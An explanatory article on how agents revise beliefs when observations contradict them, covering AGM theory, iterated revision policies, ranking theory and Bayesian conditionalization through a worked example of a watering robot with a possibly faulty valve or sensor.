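# How agents revise their beliefs and assumptions when observations contradict them

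## What it means for an observation to contradict an agent's assumptions

Belief change is the process by which an agent alters its beliefs in response to new information. An agent here is anything that acts on beliefs about its surroundings, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. Most new information is easy to accept because it fits what the agent already believed or fills a gap. An observation is harder to accept when the agent's beliefs ruled it out or made it very unlikely. Something the agent relied on may then be wrong, and it has to work out what to give up.

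Philosophers have written about belief change since antiquity, but it became a distinct subject only in the mid-1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), two lines of research came together then. Computer scientists had been developing procedures for updating databases, and philosophers, notably Isaac Levi, had been trying to work out what rational belief change requires. An older tradition, with roots in a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes, treats belief as a matter of degree and uses probability theory to determine how those degrees should change.

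### A robot, a valve and a dry reading

Consider a robot that looks after a bed of plants. It believes that the valve on its water tank opens when it sends a signal and that the sensor in the soil works. It infers that if it sends the signal, the moisture reading will rise. It sends the signal and checks the sensor, but the reading has not changed.

The robot's beliefs cannot all be true. If the valve had opened and the sensor worked, the reading would have risen. It did not rise, so the valve failed, the sensor failed, or both did. Logic alone cannot determine which. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives a household example. Someone flips a switch, sees that the light is still off, and now knows that the bulb is broken or the power is off, but not which.

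Besides the valve and the sensor working, the robot's inference depended on unstated assumptions, such as that the tank holds water, that the pipe leads to this bed, and that the water has had time to soak down to the sensor. Any of these could be false. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about how to decide which assumption to reject.

### Sentences and numbers

Theorists describe what an agent believes in two main ways, and the choice affects what a contradiction looks like.

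An agent's beliefs can be represented as a *belief set*, which contains the sentences the agent accepts as true and everything that follows from them. "The reading will rise" therefore belongs to the robot's belief set even if the robot never worked it out. No real agent draws every consequence of what it accepts, so Levi interpreted a belief set as what the agent is committed to believing, which is much more than what it actually has in mind.

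In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a belief set that contains one contradiction contains every sentence in the language. If the robot simply added "the reading stayed dry" to its existing beliefs, it would be committed to believing both that the tank is full and that the tank is empty, along with everything else it can express. To stay consistent, it has to remove at least one existing belief before adding the observation.

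The other way is to use numbers. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The agent spreads its credence over possibilities that exclude one another, so that the total comes to 1. Its *hypothesis space* is all the possibilities to which its model gives any probability. When the agent learns something, it sets the credence of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they again sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this procedure conditionalization and treats it as one of the two core norms of the Bayesian approach. The other is that credences should obey the laws of probability at any one time. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives the result:

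P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the agent's credence in the hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E (its *prior*), P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of E. The left-hand side is the credence the agent should have in H after seeing E.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the valve has failed and a 2 in 100 chance that the sensor has failed, and treats the two failures as independent. Suppose also that the reading is certain to rise if both parts work and to stay dry otherwise. The robot's credences then change as follows.

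| State of the equipment | Credence before watering | Credence after the dry reading |
|---|---|---|
| Valve and sensor both work | 0.9702 | 0 |
| Only the valve has failed | 0.0098 | 0.33 |
| Only the sensor has failed | 0.0198 | 0.66 |
| Both have failed | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The robot abandons in one step an assumption it held with 97 percent confidence. It still suspects the sensor about twice as strongly as the valve. A dry reading is equally likely under either fault, so it doesn't help the robot tell them apart. The robot suspects the sensor more only because of the failure rates it started with, and if those rates are wrong, so is its conclusion about the sensor.

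### Four kinds of surprise

Observations can contradict an agent's beliefs in different ways, and a revision rule that works well for one kind of contradiction may be useless for another.

The mildest kind of contradiction is an event that the agent thought unlikely. The dry reading in the table is an example, since the robot gave it a probability of just under 3 percent. Bayes' rule handles such events like any others. In 1919 astronomers observed during an eclipse that the Sun deflects light, as Einstein had predicted, and the result startled physicists. On the Bayesian account, the less probable the evidence was beforehand, the more it should raise an agent's credence in a theory that predicted it, provided that credence was already above zero.

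An agent cannot use Bayes' rule to update on an event it gave a probability of exactly zero, because the rule would require dividing by zero. If the robot's designers set its credence in the valve and in the sensor to 1, for example, a dry reading after watering has P(E) = 0. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) illustrates the problem with a coin. Someone gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, then learns that the coin landed on neither face. She can see that her old credences are wrong, but Bayes' rule does not supply new ones. In the paper's model, she has a ranked series of fallback credences. She adopts the first one that gives the event a positive probability and applies Bayes' rule to it. Her first fallback might allow for the coin landing on an edge, and a later one for it landing on one precisely marked spot.

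Some Bayesians hold that a sensible agent never assigns probability zero to anything that could happen, but this rule is harder to follow than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology describes a person who spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin. Her probability that the bias lies in some interval equals the interval's length, so she assigns probability zero to the coin being exactly fair, even though her credences don't look unreasonable.

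Unlike the woman with the coin, who could name the event she had ruled out, an agent may meet an event that it had no means of describing and so had given no probability, not even zero. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2019) describes a patient who knows that he has disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants and that his tests exclude the second. The patient had never considered "A, B or the first variant of C", so he has no prior probability for it to put into the formula. Piermont proposes that he first divide his old credence in C between the two variants and then conditionalize as usual. An even split gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the first variant of C. A is still twice as probable as B, which seems right because the news did not favor either over the other.

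However, the rule does not determine how the patient should divide C, and in some cases it barely constrains the new credences. If the news does not fully contain any of the old possibilities, the agent may adopt nearly any new credences, as long as whatever had probability zero still does. The robot would face a similar problem if its model covered only valves, pipes and sensors, and the gardener then explained the dry reading by telling it that the soil had begun to repel water. The robot's model has no terms for that explanation.

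An observation can also contradict an assumption about the task or about the principal, the person or body that the agent acts for and takes instructions from. The robot assumes that the gardener wants the bed moist, but the gardener shuts the valve by hand two mornings in a row. The robot could put this down to a leak or a mistake. Or the gardener may not want these plants watered, in which case the robot has been doing the wrong job. This kind of surprise differs from the others in its subject, and the gardener's act may have been one that the robot thought unlikely, had ruled out or could not describe. A false belief about the valve makes the robot fail at its task, whereas a false belief about the gardener's wishes can lead it to do harm even if it does everything correctly.

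Rules for revising beliefs about physical things such as valves may not carry over to beliefs about what someone wants or permits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief revision, researchers who applied the leading formal theory of belief change to norms had to modify it rather extensively. They had to do so even though the theory grew partly out of attempts to describe changes in legal codes, and choosing which of two conflicting norms to set aside resembles choosing which belief to drop.

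### "I was wrong" and "the world has changed"

When an observation contradicts a robot's belief that its sensor works, the robot may have been wrong all along, or the sensor may have worked until last night. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) argues that these two situations call for different rules. *Revision* incorporates new information about an unchanged world while keeping beliefs consistent. *Update* changes beliefs because the world has changed. For example, a clerk who enters a 5 percent pay rise in a personnel file is updating it, because the old entry was correct when it was made.

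The two operations can turn the same words into different conclusions. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues use the example of a basket that contains either an apple or a banana. If someone reports that there is no banana in it, the agent should discard that possibility and conclude that there is an apple. If someone instead reports having just removed the banana, supposing there was one, the agent has to consider how the removal would change each possibility. A basket with a banana would now be empty, and a basket with an apple would still have its apple, so the agent should conclude that the basket holds an apple or is empty.

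The difference determines whether the robot should trust its earlier readings. If the sensor has never worked, the robot should discard them all, along with anything it inferred from them, such as that one corner of the bed drains quickly. If the sensor failed overnight, the earlier readings are still valid.

Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* describes revision as deciding which beliefs to discard, and update as deciding which changes in the world led to the observation. It also shows that revision can apply in a changing world, provided that the truth of each sentence doesn't change with time. "The sensor works" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, but the truth of "the sensor worked at noon on Monday" never changes. If the agent dates all its sentences, update becomes very nearly a form of revision. The paper also shows that update as Katsuno and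 Mendelzon defined it is biased, because it always explains an observation by a recent change. A robot that only updated would keep concluding that something had just broken, and would never discover that it had been wrong for weeks.

An observation that contradicts a belief does not in general show, on its own, whether the world has changed or the belief was always wrong. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a reasoner who believes that a bird named Tweety has a broken wing and then has to give up that belief. The wing may have healed, or it may never have been broken. Often an agent has to both correct a belief and work out what has changed in the world. Someone who goes to bed believing that the lawn is dry and wakes to find it wet first corrects that belief, then guesses that it rained, and then works out what else rain would have changed,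 such as the state of the road.

### Three views of what the agent should do

On the first view, the agent should accept the observation and change as little else in its belief set as logic allows. On the Bayesian view, it should conditionalize, and if its prior was good, it never needs to do more. On the third view, it should test whether its model could plausibly have produced what it has seen, and look for another model if not. Ortoleva's rule, as Dominiak and colleagues describe it, resembles this third view. The agent sets a probability threshold, uses Bayes' rule for any event whose probability was above it, and reconsiders its prior after any event at or below it. With a threshold of 5 percent, the robot in the table would stop trusting its own failure rates.

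The views differ on which assumption to blame and on what a good revision rule should achieve. An agent that wants to change little needs some ranking of its beliefs to decide which to give up, a Bayesian gets the answer from the prior, and an agent whose model has failed a test may know only that something in it is wrong. Work on belief revision has mostly aimed at consistency, but consistent beliefs can still be false. If a robot blames its sensor when the valve has jammed, its beliefs may be consistent, but its plants will still be dying. A further question is which rules lead an agent to the truth, and how fast.

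Another disagreement is over how readily an agent should reconsider its assumptions. The robot will never get much watering done if it takes the valve apart after every odd reading, but if it never checks the valve, it may spend the summer sending signals to one that is stuck. The question is hardest when it concerns the gardener's wishes, because the robot then has to decide when an odd event is a reason to doubt its understanding of the job itself.

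## Changing as little as logic allows: the AGM theory

AGM, the leading formal theory of belief change, is named after the initials of its founders, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Their paper *On the logic of theory change* (1985) studied how an agent can remove a sentence from its beliefs, or add one that contradicts them, without losing more than it has to. Information is valuable, so an agent should not discard it unnecessarily. Gärdenfors (1991), in *Belief Revision and Relevance*, asks that an agent give up as few beliefs as possible when new information contradicts them.

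### Expansion, contraction and revision

The theory starts from a belief set K and a sentence p, the *input*. Cn(X) stands for everything that follows from a set of sentences X, and ¬p means "not p". An agent can change K in three ways.

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

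Logic fully determines the result of expansion but not of contraction. Deleting p is not enough, because the remaining beliefs may still imply it. For example, the plant robot believes that the valve opens, that the sensor works, and that the reading will rise if both are true. To stop believing that the reading will rise, it has to drop one of these three beliefs, and logic alone does not determine which.

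The agent can start by listing the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. Each gives up as little as possible, so the agent could keep one of them, or it could cautiously keep only what they all share. Both methods go wrong when the agent uses them to accept an input that contradicts K. Rott recalls in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that Alchourrón and Makinson found in 1982 that keeping a single subset leaves the agent with an opinion on every question it can express, including those it never considered. Keeping only the common part leaves it with nothing but the input and its consequences. The 1985 paper took a middle course, *partial meet contraction*, in which the agent selects the best of these subsets and keeps what the selected ones share.

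Revision then needs no separate treatment. The agent first contracts by the negation of the input, which makes room for it, and then expands by the input itself. Theorists call this the *Levi identity*:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The robot first gives up "the reading will rise", along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it, and then adds "the reading stayed dry". If it added the new sentence first, its belief set would contain every sentence, and it could no longer tell which ones it used to believe. The identity also has a converse, K ÷ p = K ∩ (K * ¬p). To give up p, the agent keeps only the beliefs it would still hold after learning that p is false.

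### The postulates

AGM theorists express their requirements for revision as postulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief revision lists six basic and two supplementary ones.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The new belief set contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent accepts the input. |
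| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond what its old beliefs and the input jointly imply. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If the input contradicts nothing, the agent just adds it. |
| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | A consistent input never leads to contradictory beliefs. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
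| Superexpansion | K * (p & q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Learning p and q together yields nothing that learning p and then adding q would not. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p & q) | The reverse also holds, as long as q is compatible with what the agent believes after learning p. |

None of the eight postulates determines whether the robot should blame the valve or the sensor. The six basic postulates constrain each revision separately. The two supplementary ones concern how the agent would respond to different inputs, and they rule out incompatible choices.

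### Entrenchment and plausibility

To choose between the valve and the sensor, the robot needs to rank its beliefs. Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed *epistemic entrenchment*, an ordering by how much each belief contributes to inquiry and deliberation. Laws of nature explain more than single facts, for example, so an agent should generally keep the law and give up the fact. Rott describes entrenchment in terms of how readily the agent would retract a belief. If it learns that two of its beliefs cannot both be true and drops only one, the belief it keeps is more entrenched. A belief can never be more entrenched than something it implies, because an agent that gives up the consequence must give up the belief as well.

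The same information can take the form of a *plausibility ordering*, which ranks possible worlds (complete descriptions of how things might be) from most to least plausible. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. To revise by p, it finds the most plausible of the worlds where p is true and believes whatever is true in all of them.

Adam Grove proved in 1988 that this procedure is equivalent to the postulates. Every plausibility ordering that has K's worlds at the top yields a revision rule satisfying all eight postulates, and every rule that satisfies them comes from some such ordering (Huber 2013, *Belief Revision I*). An agent that obeys the postulates therefore acts as if it had ranked every possibility before making the observation. A parallel theorem holds for entrenchment.

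Suppose the robot has just sent the signal to its valve and considers four worlds, in this order of plausibility:

- A: the valve and the sensor both work, and the reading rises.
- B: only the sensor has failed, and the reading stays dry.
- C: only the valve has failed, and the reading stays dry.
- D: both have failed, and the reading stays dry.

At first the robot believes it is in A. The dry reading excludes A, and B is the most plausible world left, so the robot now believes that the sensor has failed and the valve works. Entrenchment gives the same answer. A belief is more entrenched if the first world where it is false is further down the list. "The sensor works" is first false at B and "the valve works" at C, so the robot gives up its belief that the sensor works.

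A robot with credences would still have given the valve about a one-in-three chance of being at fault. The AGM robot simply believes that the valve works, though it will change its mind if later observations exclude B. If its designers had ranked B and C equally, it would have concluded that exactly one part had failed and had no opinion about which. The theory does not determine which ranking the designers should use.

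### Do the postulates keep changes small?

Rott argues that the AGM postulates do not enforce minimal change, though many authors describe it as the theory's hallmark. An agent that accepts a contradicting input and forgets everything else it believed satisfies all eight postulates. Rott calls such a revision *amnesic*. The agent treats all worlds that conflict with its current beliefs as equally plausible, so after any surprise it believes only what it has just observed. If the robot revised its beliefs this way, it would no longer know where the tank is after one dry reading.

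Comparing belief sets does not identify the smallest change either. Rott proves that if two revised belief sets both accept the contradicting input, each differs from the old beliefs in some way that the other does not. The forgetful robot loses more beliefs, but only the robot that blames its sensor gains the belief that the sensor has failed. Rott concludes that researchers had been citing the principle of minimal change without following it.

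One response is to add a requirement of relevance. Gärdenfors proposes that an agent should keep every belief that is irrelevant to the input. In 1999 Rohit Parikh suggested using shared vocabulary to decide what is relevant. If the belief set divides into parts that have no terms in common, a revision should affect only the parts that share terms with the input. The agent would then keep its belief about the tank's location after a dry reading. Such requirements are compatible with the AGM postulates but do not follow from them. The postulates do guarantee that all the agent's choices fit a single ranking of worlds. How many beliefs the agent loses depends on how finely that ranking distinguishes the worlds its beliefs rule out.

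### Inputs an agent should reject

Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates because it requires the agent to believe any new information it receives. If the soil sensor reports a moisture level of 140 percent, the robot has to believe the report, even though it ought to doubt it.

A defender of AGM can answer that the robot has chosen the wrong input. The robot observed that the sensor displayed 140 percent, and it can accept that without believing anything absurd about the soil. In the example above, the input was likewise that the reading stayed dry, not that the soil did, so the robot could blame the sensor. This answer works when the agent can separate a report from its content, but even then the agent may have misread the display.

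Other theorists have dropped Success. In *non-prioritized revision* the input has no automatic priority over the agent's existing beliefs, and the agent may reject it. There are several versions:

- In Makinson's *screened revision*, the agent protects a set of core beliefs. It ignores any input that contradicts them and revises by any other.
- In *credibility-limited revision*, the agent has a set of sentences it regards as credible and ignores any input outside it.
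- In *selective revision*, the agent may accept part of an input. From the report of 140 percent, the robot might accept only that the soil is wet.

Each version also needs a standard for which beliefs are core, which information is credible or which part of the new information to accept, and a bad standard can make an error permanent. If the robot's core beliefs include "the valve works", the robot will reject even the gardener's report that the valve is stuck.

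### Recovery

The most debated of AGM's postulates for contraction is *Recovery*: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. If the agent gives up p and then adds it back, all its old beliefs must return. That seems right for someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a case where Recovery seems wrong. Someone has read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells him that the book is a novel, and he stops believing that she had any children. Then a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. Recovery then requires him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although his only evidence for that was the novel. Because his old belief set contained "she had a son", it also contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which he probably never thought about. Recovery makes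 him keep that conditional after he has lost the belief it came from.

One remedy is to work with a *belief base*, which leaves out beliefs the agent holds only because they follow from others. The reader's base contained "she had a son" and "she had a daughter". When he drops both, he also loses the conditional, and the new information restores only "she had a child". A base also records some of the structure behind an agent's beliefs. Suppose Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, independently, that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their belief sets on these questions are the same, but their bases differ. If they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe will still expect Smith to vote for it, while Bob will expect her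 not to.

Avoiding Recovery without belief bases has proved hard. Under the most plausible attempt, *severe withdrawal*, an agent that can give up one of two unrelated beliefs while keeping the other cannot do the reverse. But the dispute makes little difference to an agent facing a contradicting observation, because Rott notes that the effects of Recovery disappear when contraction is only a step in a revision. Recovery preserves sentences of the form "if p, then ...", and once the agent accepts ¬p, all of those follow from it anyway.

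### What happens at the second observation

AGM has a more serious gap when a second observation arrives. Huber describes Sophia, who believes that it will rain on Tuesday, that Wednesday will be sunny, and that weather forecasts are always reliable. On Monday she learns that the forecast is for rain on both days. Sunshine on Wednesday is her least entrenched belief, so she gives it up. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are not always reliable, and AGM does not determine which she should conclude. Her old entrenchment ordering guided the first revision, but that revision produced only a new belief set, not the new ordering she needs for the second.

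An agent may also fill this gap badly without breaking any AGM postulate. Suppose that after the dry reading, the gardener digs into the bed and finds the soil dry, which leaves worlds C and D. The robot had ranked C above D, and the dry reading gave it no reason to change that, since the reading is dry in both. But the postulates don't limit the ordering it uses after the first revision, so it may rank D higher the second time and conclude that both parts have failed.

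Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argue that the AGM postulates are too weak for sequences of observations and add four more. In their version, K must stand for the agent's whole belief state, including its ordering.

1. If q entails p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. When the later input is at least as specific as the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference to what the agent ends up believing.
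2. If q entails ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. A later input that contradicts the earlier one cancels it.
3. If K * q contains p, so does (K * p) * q. If the agent would believe p after learning q, having learned p first should not prevent it.
4. If K * q does not contain ¬p, neither does (K * p) * q. If learning q would leave p open, having learned p first should not make the agent reject it.

Under the first postulate, the robot must conclude that only the valve has failed, as it would have without the reading, because "the soil is dry" entails "the reading stayed dry" in all four of its worlds. In terms of the ordering, an agent that learns p has to keep the order among the worlds where p is true and the order among those where p is false. It may move the worlds where p is true up relative to the others, but not down.

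The second postulate is harder to accept. Suppose the robot has no idea whether anyone has fed or mulched the bed, and the gardener reports having done both. Later the gardener says that the bed was not fed after all. This correction contradicts the earlier report, which the postulate treats as a single unit, so the robot has to believe what it would have believed had it heard only the correction. It therefore loses its belief about the mulch as well, although the gardener corrected only the claim about feeding.

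Sequences of revisions also raise doubts about Vacuity, one of the original postulates. Lin, in *Belief Revision Theory*, adapts a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots and suspends judgment about whether both are Italian or both French. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. Nothing she now believes rules this out, so by Vacuity she must keep her belief that Satie is French and conclude that all three are. Lin's agent instead stops believing that Satie is French, because all three might be Italian, and this doesn't seem irrational. But whether she should do so depends on how she ranks the possibilities. If she prefers to change as few of her original beliefs as possible, Vacuity gives the right answer, because she has to change one of them if all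 three are French and two if all three are Italian.

### Three policies for changing the ordering

Darwiche and Pearl's postulates still leave much of the new ordering open, so an agent needs a definite policy. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, compare three:

- *Conditioning* deletes every world where the input is false and keeps the order of the rest.
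- *Lexicographic revision* deletes nothing. It moves all the worlds where the input is true above all the worlds where it is false, and keeps the old order within each group.
- *Minimal revision* moves only the most plausible worlds where the input is true to the top and leaves everything else in its old order.

Suppose the robot sees the dry reading and then the gardener dips the sensor in a glass of water and finds that it works. The reading excludes A. The test excludes B and D. Only C, in which the valve alone has failed, fits both. Starting from the order A, B, C, D, the policies give these results:

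| Policy | Order after the dry reading | Order after the sensor test | What the robot then believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | B, C, D | C | Only the valve has failed |
| Lexicographic revision | B, C, D, A | C, A, B, D | Only the valve has failed |
| Minimal revision | B, A, C, D | A, B, C, D | Both parts work |

Under minimal revision, the robot goes back to its original belief that both parts work and the reading rose, although it saw the reading stay dry and nobody has told it otherwise. The policy had put A just below B, so when the test excluded B, the robot returned to A. The four added postulates do not prevent this, because none of their conditions applies to this pair of observations.

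*Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (2023) identifies two principles behind minimal revision: change your mind as little as possible, and believe whatever nothing contradicts. But each new belief enters at the lowest possible level and is the first to go when the next conflict arises. In an example Rott takes from Darwiche and Pearl, an agent that starts with no opinions learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and then that Fred is not a bird. Under minimal revision, it no longer believes that Fred is red. Old beliefs can also be too hard to remove. In another of Rott's examples, an agent believes that Barney is French or Flemish, and learns first that he is not French and then that he is not Flemish. It ends up believing that he is French. Baltag and colleagues show that minimal revision can also keep an agent from ever settling on the truth.

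Conditioning and lexicographic revision agree as long as all the observations can be true together, but differ when the observations contradict each other. Suppose the gardener now opens the valve and finds that it works too. Conditioning has already deleted every world where the valve works, so the robot is left with no worlds. Under lexicographic revision, the robot ranks A first again and concludes that it must have misread the dry reading. The three reports cannot all be true, and lexicographic revision rejects the oldest. That is reasonable if newer reports are more reliable, but if the robot has a good view of its display and the gardener is careless, the robot would do better to trust the display.

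*Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) places minimal and lexicographic revision at opposite extremes of what Darwiche and Pearl's postulates allow, and proposes *restrained revision* between them. It works like minimal revision but also breaks ties in favor of worlds where the input is true. This preserves the belief that Fred is red, but it does not help the robot, whose ordering has no ties to break. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, there are many such policies, and opinions differ widely on which are adequate.

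### Ranking theory

The three policies don't account for how strongly an observation supports its conclusion. Wolfgang Spohn's *ranking theory* does, by giving each world a number for its degree of implausibility, with 0 for the most plausible. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any world where it is true. An agent believes p when ¬p has a rank above 0, and believes it more firmly the higher that rank is. Each input comes with a firmness n. The agent shifts all the worlds where the input is true together, so that the lowest is at 0, and shifts all the others together, so that the lowest of them is at n. Suppose the robot starts with A at 0, B at 1, C at 2 and D at 3. If it accepts the dry reading with firmness 3, B moves to 0, C to 1, D to 2 and A to 3. When the sensor test then excludes B and D, C is more plausible than A, and the robot concludes that the valve has failed. If it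 accepts the reading with firmness 1, because the display was hard to read, A and C are both at 1. After the test, the robot believes that either it misread the display or the valve has failed, but has no opinion about which.

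## Updating probabilities: the Bayesian view that a good prior needs no reconsidering

In ranking theory, someone has to decide how firmly the agent should accept each observation. A Bayesian agent gets this from its prior, which already specifies how probable each observation would be under each hypothesis. The agent therefore needs only conditionalization to handle a surprising observation.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson split conditionalization into two requirements. *Certainty* requires the agent's credence in what it has learned to become 1. *Rigidity* requires its credences conditional on what it has learned to stay the same. A dry reading can therefore change the robot's opinion of its sensor, but not its view of what a dry reading would imply about the sensor. The prior already included that view, and if it was sound, the robot has nothing to reconsider.

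### Two dry readings

Suppose the robot gives a credence of 0.01 to its sensor being broken. After watering, a dry reading has a probability of 0.9 if the sensor is broken and 0.02 if it works. The 0.02 covers everything else that could go wrong, such as a jammed valve. After one dry reading, Bayes' rule gives:

P(broken | dry) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0288 ≈ 0.31

If the robot waters again and gets a second dry reading, its credence that the sensor is broken rises to 0.95. Each dry reading is 45 times as probable with a broken sensor as with a working one, so it multiplies the odds of a broken sensor by 45. If the second reading had risen instead, the credence would have fallen to about 0.04. Because these updates already change how much the robot trusts its sensor, it needs no separate rule for when to start doubting it.

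The calculation assumes that the readings are independent of one another, given whether the sensor works. Suppose instead that a working sensor reads dry only when the valve has jammed, and that a jammed valve stays jammed. After one dry reading, a working sensor is then certain to give another, and the robot's credence that the sensor is broken falls from 0.31 to 0.29 after the second. A Bayesian can correctly answer that a good prior would have treated the jammed valve as a separate, lasting fault, but whoever sets the prior has to think of that fault first.

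The robot may also be unsure what its display showed. Richard Jeffrey extended conditionalization to such cases by averaging over what the agent might have observed. If the robot is 80 percent sure that the first reading was dry, its credence that the sensor is broken rises to 0.25 instead of 0.31.

### Bets and plans

The best-known argument for conditionalization is that agents who plan to do anything else can be made to lose money. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that the agent considers fair one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example with two sentences, S and T. The agent's credence in T is 0.2, and its credence in S conditional on T is 0.5. It is about to find out whether T is true. If T is true, it plans to raise its credence in S to 0.6, although conditionalization requires 0.5. A bookmaker who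 knows the plan arranges three bets:

1. The agent pays 2 cents for a bet that returns 10 cents if T is true.
2. The agent sells the bookmaker, for 50 cents, a bet that pays $1 if S is true. If T is false, they cancel this bet and the agent returns the 50 cents.
3. If T turns out to be true, the agent pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if S is true.

Each price matches the agent's credence at the time. If T is false, the agent loses the 2 cents it paid for the first bet. If T is true, it makes 8 cents on the first bet but loses 10 by selling a bet on S for 50 cents and buying it back for 60. Either way, it loses 2 cents overall. If it had planned to move to a credence below 0.5, the bookmaker could have swapped the buying and selling. Nobody can do this to an agent that obeys the laws of probability and conditionalizes.

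According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Paul Teller published the first proof in 1973 and credited the idea to David Lewis. The bookmaker has to know at the outset which way the agent's credence will move, so the argument works only against an agent that has fixed its updating rule in advance. An agent that decides what to think only after learning the evidence is not exposed to a sure loss, whatever it decides. The argument therefore applies to a robot whose program fixes its response to every reading, but it does not rule out unplanned reconsideration.

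Critics also object that this style of argument proves too much. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* points out that such arguments also support the Reflection Principle, on which an agent's present credences should defer to the credences it expects to have later. That principle has convincing counterexamples. Someone who expects to be drunk by midnight, and to be sure then that she can drive safely, should not be sure of it now. Briggs proposed a test for separating good arguments of this kind from bad ones, but the paper argues that the test fails in some cases of self-doubt.

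A second argument uses plans instead of bets. Suppose that replacing the sensor costs 4 units and leaving a broken one in place costs 10. Before watering, the robot decides what it will do if the reading is dry. Planning to replace the sensor in that case has an expected cost of 0.0288 × 4, or about 0.12. Planning to leave it has an expected cost of 0.009 × 10, or 0.09, so the robot plans to leave it. When the dry reading comes, a robot that conditionalizes has a credence of 0.31 that the sensor is broken. It expects leaving the sensor to cost 3.1 units, less than the 4 for replacing it, so it keeps to its plan. A robot that jumped to a credence of 0.5 would replace the sensor, which it had earlier judged to be the worse choice.

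Economists call this agreement between earlier plans and later choices *dynamic consistency*. Conditionalizing preserves it because it divides the credences in "broken and dry" and "working and dry" by the same number, so the ranking of the robot's options stays the same. Any other change to the credences would reverse the ranking for some set of costs. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* calls dynamic consistency the main justification for Bayesian updating, and Ghirardato (2002) formally proves the connection in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*. Greaves and Wallace replaced practical costs with a measure of accuracy and showed that an agent also expects its credences to be most accurate if it plans to conditionalize.

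These arguments establish what an agent should plan to do. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, notes that they need a further premise, namely that an agent should carry out its plan unless it has acquired a reason to abandon it. A Bayesian will say that a dry reading is not such a reason, because the agent made the plan for that case.

### Thinking of everything in advance

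Leonard Savage, who founded Bayesian decision theory, thought that reaching a good prior takes careful adjustment. As Binmore (2017) describes the process in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the agent starts from gut feelings and asks what it would believe after each observation it might make. If the answers are inconsistent, it revises them and checks again. Savage did this himself when he learned that his answers to a choice problem posed by the economist Maurice Allais were inconsistent. On this view, once the agent has finished, no observation can give it a reason to change its prior, because it has already considered them all.

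Savage thought this possible only in a *small world*, where the agent can examine every possibility before acting. He called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory anywhere else. Binmore argues that later Bayesians ignored the restriction. An agent with limited computing power will examine likely events closely and unlikely ones hardly at all. If a neglected event then occurs, as in the credit crunch of 2007–2008, the agent would be foolish not to reconsider its prior. It would be doing analysis that it lacked the computing power to do earlier, and the result may differ from what conditionalization gives. The argument from plans has much less force here, because the agent never made a considered plan for this event.

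### A credence of zero

Updating can never correct one kind of bad prior. The table uses the same probabilities as before and shows the robot's credence, after repeated dry readings, that its sensor is broken.

| Prior credence | After one dry reading | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.99998 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

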